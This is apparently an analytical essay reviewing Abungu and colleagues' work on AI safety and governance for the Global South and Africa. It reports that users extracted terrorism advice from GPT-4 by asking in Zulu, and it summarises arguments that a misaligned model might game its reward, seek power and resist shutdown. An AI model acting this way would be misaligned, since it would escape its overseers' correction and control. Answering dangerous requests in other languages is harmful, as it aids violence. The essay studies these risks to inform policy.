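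The other case concerned medicine patents. TRIPS, a 1994 trade agreement, required members of the World Trade Organization to protect patents for at least 20 years, which kept HIV drugs expensive while the epidemic was killing people in South Africa, Brazil and elsewhere. African governments and their allies argued that public health should come first. In 2001 members confirmed that a government could license another manufacturer to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. Two years later they allowed countries without drug factories to import the copies.

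India had leverage in both fights. It was the world's third-largest carbon emitter, so a climate agreement without it would have been much weaker, and its manufacturers could produce cheap generic drugs. The United States and China could reach an agreement on advanced AI that covered nearly all leading developers without asking Kenya or Brazil. The claim about international rules therefore depends partly on the other three, because a country that hosts training sites or important developers has leverage. Abungu and colleagues replied that excluding the Global South would breed suspicion of any agreement and anger citizens of rich countries, some of whom have family ties there. They offered no evidence that this anger would be strong enough to change a treaty.

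In both cases, developing countries won permission to do less than the original rules or the rich countries' commitments required. That was fair in Paris, and it saved lives for HIV drugs. But if developing countries won a similar exemption from AI safety rules, companies could move risky training there. The precedents show that Global South countries can loosen international rules, but give less reason to expect that these countries would push for stricter ones.

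Abungu and his co-authors feared that governments would come to see highly capable AI as essential to development, and would then oppose strict international rules, relax privacy law to attract training runs and keep data labelling cheap. They saw early signs of this in Africa's national AI strategies and in a report by the consultancy Access Partnership and the University of Pretoria. The report cited a projection that AI could double growth rates in countries such as the United States and China by 2035, and urged African countries to adopt the technology to share in the gains.

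That report dates from 2018 and deals with AI in fields such as farming, health care and banking. A government can want software that spots crop disease without wanting a system that outperforms the best human strategists. The 2023 paper sometimes moves too quickly from enthusiasm for AI in general to enthusiasm for the dangerous kind. The first could still lead to the second if companies persuade governments that the most powerful models are also the best for farms and clinics.

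The AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, was a test of the paper's argument. The series had begun as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, a month before the paper, and this was the first summit held in the Global South. India organised it around "people, planet and progress", with seven themes that included economic development, wider access to AI resources, and safe and trusted AI. Safety, the purpose of the first summit, was now one theme among several, as the authors might have feared. But rich countries had already been losing interest in strict rules without any prompting from the Global South. France had called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the American and British governments had declined to sign the declaration there.

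The summit gave the authors part of what they had asked for. They wanted Global South countries included from the start, and suggested training conferences where officials could learn about the risks and benefits of highly capable AI. Malonza has continued this kind of work, co-moderating a roundtable on what safe and trusted AI means for Africa, as Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* records. But the paper also proposed attaching conditions to aid and loans to persuade poor countries to tax their labelling industry. Many African governments remember the conditions that lenders imposed in the 1980s and 1990s, and using the same method for AI safety would probably create the suspicion that the authors hoped to avoid.

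## The risks of highly capable AI for the Global South, and work from 2024 to 2026

A year after the paper on bystanders, which dealt with what Global South countries could do about advanced AI, Abungu turned to the harm it might do to their people. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes six ways this might happen. The lead authors were Abungu and Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a Harvard law student and former ILINA fellow. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper in December 2024. It complements the earlier paper because a government that sees no danger to its own citizens has little reason to use whatever influence it has.

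The term "highly capable AI" here covers systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people. This is broader than in the 2023 paper by Abungu and colleagues, which reserved the term for strategic planners that outperform the best humans. The authors still expect highly capable systems to pursue long-term goals with little supervision, but several of the risks they describe don't depend on that. For example, a program that answers phones as well as a person can put a call centre out of business even if it has no long-term goals.

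They also leave Singapore out of the Global South, along with China, Hong Kong and Macau. This makes sense in a paper about vulnerability, since Singapore is rich and well governed. But much of the 2023 paper's evidence that Global South countries have large data centres and skilled developers came from Singapore, so its claims about influence are weaker under the new list.

### From capability to harm

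Poor countries have often grown richer by selling cheap labour, first in export factories and later in call centres and IT services. Abungu and his colleagues, drawing on work by the economist Anton Korinek and his co-authors, expect AI to take over the online work first, as companies in rich countries bring it home and automate it. Robots could later let companies do the same with factory work. Most of the gains would go to the countries that build the models.

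Suppose a London firm pays $6 an hour for an agent in Nairobi because one in Britain would cost $20. If software can do the same work for $1 an hour, no wage a Kenyan could live on will win the job back.

Press reports about outsourcing and an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study support the first step, but the rest is economists' forecasting. In the IMF study, about 60% of jobs in rich countries were exposed to AI, compared with 26% in the poorest, where more people farm or trade in markets. Most of the damage would therefore have to come through lost exports, and cheap AI services might offset some of it.

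Armed conflict is already common in many of these countries. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. AI could make these conflicts deadlier by letting a few people direct many drones, attack without risking their own fighters and hide who was responsible. The authors also fear that AI could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

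Some researchers doubt that armed groups in poor countries could get hold of such systems, because they lack the chips and the expertise. The authors reply that foreign powers often arm the factions they favour, as critics accuse Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates of doing in Sudan. Armed groups could also smuggle systems in or adapt commercial drones. The argument about access is convincing, but it is less clear that attackers would gain more from AI than defenders. Some African governments already use AI in drones and surveillance against extremist groups.

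An autocrat relies on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders that AI agents might carry out. AI agents could also watch dissidents around the clock, block their posts and send them threats at little cost. The authors argue that many Global South countries have weak defences against this because their courts are corrupt, their civil society groups lack money and their privacy laws are missing or unenforced.

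Besides history, they cite current evidence, including reports that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use AI surveillance against journalists and activists. But they rely too heavily on the history. They call it "infinitely likely" that officials will feel emboldened to repeat what earlier rulers did for a long time. By their own count, only four Latin American countries were free of dictatorship in 1977, yet by 1990 most of the region had elected governments.

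The authors argue that a chatbot that knows a great deal about its user and talks as naturally as a friend could win enough trust to change what the user believes or does. They think people in the Global South would be easier to manipulate this way because people there trust AI more and have had less schooling. One survey found higher trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in rich countries. Adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66% in 2020, against 89% worldwide.

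Neither link is strong. The paper's definition of the Global South excludes China. The education research it cites is about belief in misinformation, and the authors can only suppose that manipulation by a machine works the same way. International surveys of this kind also tend to reach literate people with internet access, so those who trust AI and those who can't read may be different people.

The evidence on culture is stronger for bias in the models than for its effects on users. The internet text used to train language models over-represents rich Western countries, and researchers have found that the models answer psychological questions much as educated Westerners do. One study compared two OpenAI models and attributed a shift towards more secular values to RLHF, which trains models using human ratings. The authors argue that if businesses and governments everywhere adopt such models,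 users will absorb those values and some local cultures may disappear. They cite no study showing that users' values changed.

They also doubt that local developers could solve the problem by fine-tuning, because they think it "exceedingly hard" to change what a model has learned to treat as wrong. In 2023 Abungu and colleagues had feared nearly the opposite, that developers in India or Singapore could cheaply turn a well-behaved open model into a dangerous one. Both could be true, because it probably takes far less data to remove a model's refusals than to teach it the moral outlook of a community that has published little online. The 2024 paper does not make this distinction, so it dismisses local models too quickly.

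The last risk is mass death from misaligned AI. Developers reward a model for behaviour that seems to match what they want, but the reward may leave something out, or the people rating its answers may approve a bad one by mistake. The model can then learn a goal that nobody intended. More resources would help it achieve almost any goal, and being shut down would stop it from doing so, so a capable enough system might seek power and resist shutdown. The paper's examples of misaligned behaviour are minor, such as a program that wins a game by exploiting a glitch. Its claims about power-seeking and mass death rest on argument, although many AI researchers take them seriously.

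Unlike the other five risks, extinction also doesn't depend on vulnerabilities specific to the Global South, since it would kill people everywhere. The authors reply that mass death would be especially unjust in countries that had gained little from AI. They add that extinction would conflict with many communities' traditions of caring for future generations, citing a 1955 work on southern Africa.

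In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) looked for a form of misalignment unique to Africa and found none. The mathematics of training is the same everywhere, and a model that learns to exploit its reward will do so wherever it is used. They concluded that African conditions, such as languages with little training data, are more likely to expose faults the model already had.

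### What a government can do

Abungu and colleagues think that Global South governments would achieve little by regulating the use of highly capable AI within their borders. If people can reach a model over the internet, they can get around a ban with a virtual private network, which disguises where they are. Some people get past even China's firewall. A government could try to restrict the computers that run the model, but it would struggle to identify them, and they might be in another country. Most regulators in the Global South are also short of money and AI expertise.

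This is a good argument about individuals determined to use a banned model, but banks, hospitals and employers can lose their licences. A Kenyan lender that uses a foreign model to refuse loans is still subject to Kenyan law, and Abungu's article on discrimination proposed regulating such companies. Domestic law can't stop a misaligned system abroad, but it might still protect people from a good deal of manipulation and unfair treatment by companies at home.

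To support their pessimism, the authors wrote that, to their knowledge, no Global South regulator had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. They seem to have missed Brazil, where the data protection authority ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' public posts to train its AI, and threatened a daily fine. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object.

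That case concerned training, so the authors' statement may still be true if read narrowly. But the case fits poorly with their wider argument, because the regulator used an ordinary privacy law to interfere with the development of AI, where they most want Global South countries to have a say. Brazil has more than 200 million people, so Meta could not easily leave. Malawi would have found it harder to get the same concessions.

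The paper urges governments to act while companies are still developing the technology. It proposes that they appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI in particular, write policies and eventually laws to address its risks, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments to consider the effects on poorer countries. The expert groups would cost little and could start at once. A coalition would need something to bargain with, and the paper says little about what that would be.

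There was also less time than the authors thought. They expected highly capable AI in "five to 10 years", or late 2029 at the earliest. In late 2026, AI systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The paper's first definition of highly capable AI is AI that does economically valuable work at or above the human level, and by that definition it has already arrived in some fields. Robots are further behind, so the threat to online work is more immediate than the threat to factory work.

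African governments don't seem to have shifted their attention accordingly. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements from ten African states and the African Union (AU), and AI strategies from thirteen countries and the AU. They found that every strategy put heavy emphasis on development, but they rated attention to safety high in only two countries' strategies, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and low in six. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They said little about the most advanced systems or who would control them.

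Several of the strategies are older than the CIGI paper, so the study can't show that governments considered the paper's advice and rejected it. The study also measures what governments wrote and said, which may differ from what they do. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored low.

### Proposals for an African institution

Abungu's next publications dealt with who in Africa would do the work. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, had recently set up the Africa AI Council to coordinate AI policy. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, which the Brookings Institution published in May 2025, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) asked the council to convene a temporary group of experts who would agree on a regional position and represent Africa abroad. A permanent task force would then check whether the models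 in use on the continent met its safety standards.

They favoured a regional body because few African countries could build their own quickly. To show why someone in Africa should test models, they gave the example of users who had got GPT-4 to give advice on committing terrorism by asking in Zulu. Companies do much of their safety training in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

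The authors expected the council to avoid heavy regulation, but a task force without legal powers could not keep a dangerous model off the market even if it found one. They partly recognised this weakness. They also overstated Africa's exclusion from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, of which Kenya was a founding member in November 2024. They named Abungu's own ILINA Program as one of the organisations the council might build on, which is a reasonable suggestion, although he has an interest in the choice.

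In August 2025, Segun, Adams and colleagues went further in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They called for an African AI Safety Institute, a yearly AU forum, public education about AI, protection for the people most exposed to AI's economic effects, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. They found that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Abungu is one of 25 authors, so the paper is poor evidence of his own views. Its definition of AI safety includes social, environmental and existential risks, but much of its evidence concerns harm that has already happened, such as altered audio clips that inflamed ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election.

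Segun and colleagues wrote that Africa had no dedicated centre for AI safety research and policy. The continent has since gained one at the University of Cape Town, as AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* records. Researchers there were among Abungu's co-authors by February 2026. The hub can study and test models but is not a regulator.

Another Brookings article, *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, is linked from ILINA's home page and cites the CIGI paper. It is probably not by Abungu, because Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, had announced a piece on the subject by Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA. The article argues that openly available models do not put African safety researchers on an equal footing, partly because few can afford to run them. In a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform,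 only 1% had a suitable processor on site and 4% paid to use one remotely. The rest used ordinary laptops or free services.

### Slow harms and sudden ones

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) objects to the priorities of the field in which Abungu works. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a think tank, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She accepts that worries about models that deceive people or help make weapons are legitimate, but she argues that safety institutes concentrate on these dangers and neglect the harm ordinary systems do where institutions are weak. Her examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers, welfare software that allows no appeal, and machine translation that translated antibiotics as insecticides. A model could cause all of these harms even if it passed every test for dangerous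 abilities.

Abungu has written about such harms himself, in his 2022 article on credit scoring and the people who can't challenge it. His 2026 paper with Ireri also shares Orembo's main premise, that a test in a rich country may reveal little about a model's effects elsewhere. Ireri and colleagues point out that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. A safeguard that relies on a person watching the system may fail during a power or internet outage.

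Ireri and colleagues also want to change how severe harm is defined. Leading AI companies define it as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of a year's output in Britain but 150% in Kenya, so Kenya could suffer ruinous damage that fell far below the companies' threshold. Ireri and colleagues keep the threshold for deaths and injuries but set the economic one at 5% of a country's GDP. That is about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa.

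But the harm must also be sudden and must be something that would not have occurred without advanced AI, which excludes much of what concerns Orembo. Ireri and colleagues class 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a social effect of AI that needs other methods. They want to concentrate scarce resources on the worst cases, which is sensible, but those cases are hard to separate from the rest in practice.

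Their own example of AI in African health care shows the difficulty. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If each clinic saw 15,000 patients a year and the AI gave fatal advice to one in 10,000, 1,500 people would die each year across the programme, but only one or two at each clinic, where the staff might notice nothing unusual. The paper's main threshold for a severe risk is thousands of deaths over months, so this kind of slow harm, which Orembo describes, would probably not count.

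The condition that harm be sudden would also rule out some of the dangers in the CIGI paper, because countries would lose their advantage in cheap labour over years and their cultures might decline over generations. Abungu has written about both sudden and gradual harms, but he and his co-authors have not explained how a government with only a few experts should divide those experts' time between the two.

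The practical disagreement is smaller, because Orembo also wants a regional safety institute, working through the AU. Its staff could test whether a model gives dangerous advice in Zulu and whether it translates a prescription correctly. Both tests would require much the same language skills, though the staff would still have to decide which to run first.

### Current roles and research on liability

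Abungu's 2026 paper with Ireri gives his affiliations as Cambridge and ILINA, and LawAI lists him as a research affiliate. CSER also listed him as a research affiliate in early 2025, but it is unclear whether he still held that post in late 2026. The latest version of his LawAI profile no longer mentions CSER, although another version does.

Abungu was still supervising students at Strathmore in March 2025, when Mark Gitau submitted a law dissertation, *Legally Mandated Pre-Deployment Evaluations* (2025), on testing medical AI in Africa before it is used. A Mark Gitau of ILINA, very likely the same person, was one of Abungu's co-authors the following year.

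LawAI lists liability for highly capable AI among Abungu's recent research subjects, but he doesn't appear to have published a paper on it. Liability law determines who pays after an accident, and the prospect of paying can make a company more careful. Under a negligence rule, the victim usually has to prove that the developer took too little care. Strict liability removes that requirement, which would help a victim who can't inspect the model.

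A Kenyan with a claim against an American developer would still need a court with authority over the company and a way to collect the money. Compensation also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can go bankrupt after paying for only a fraction of the damage, and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.
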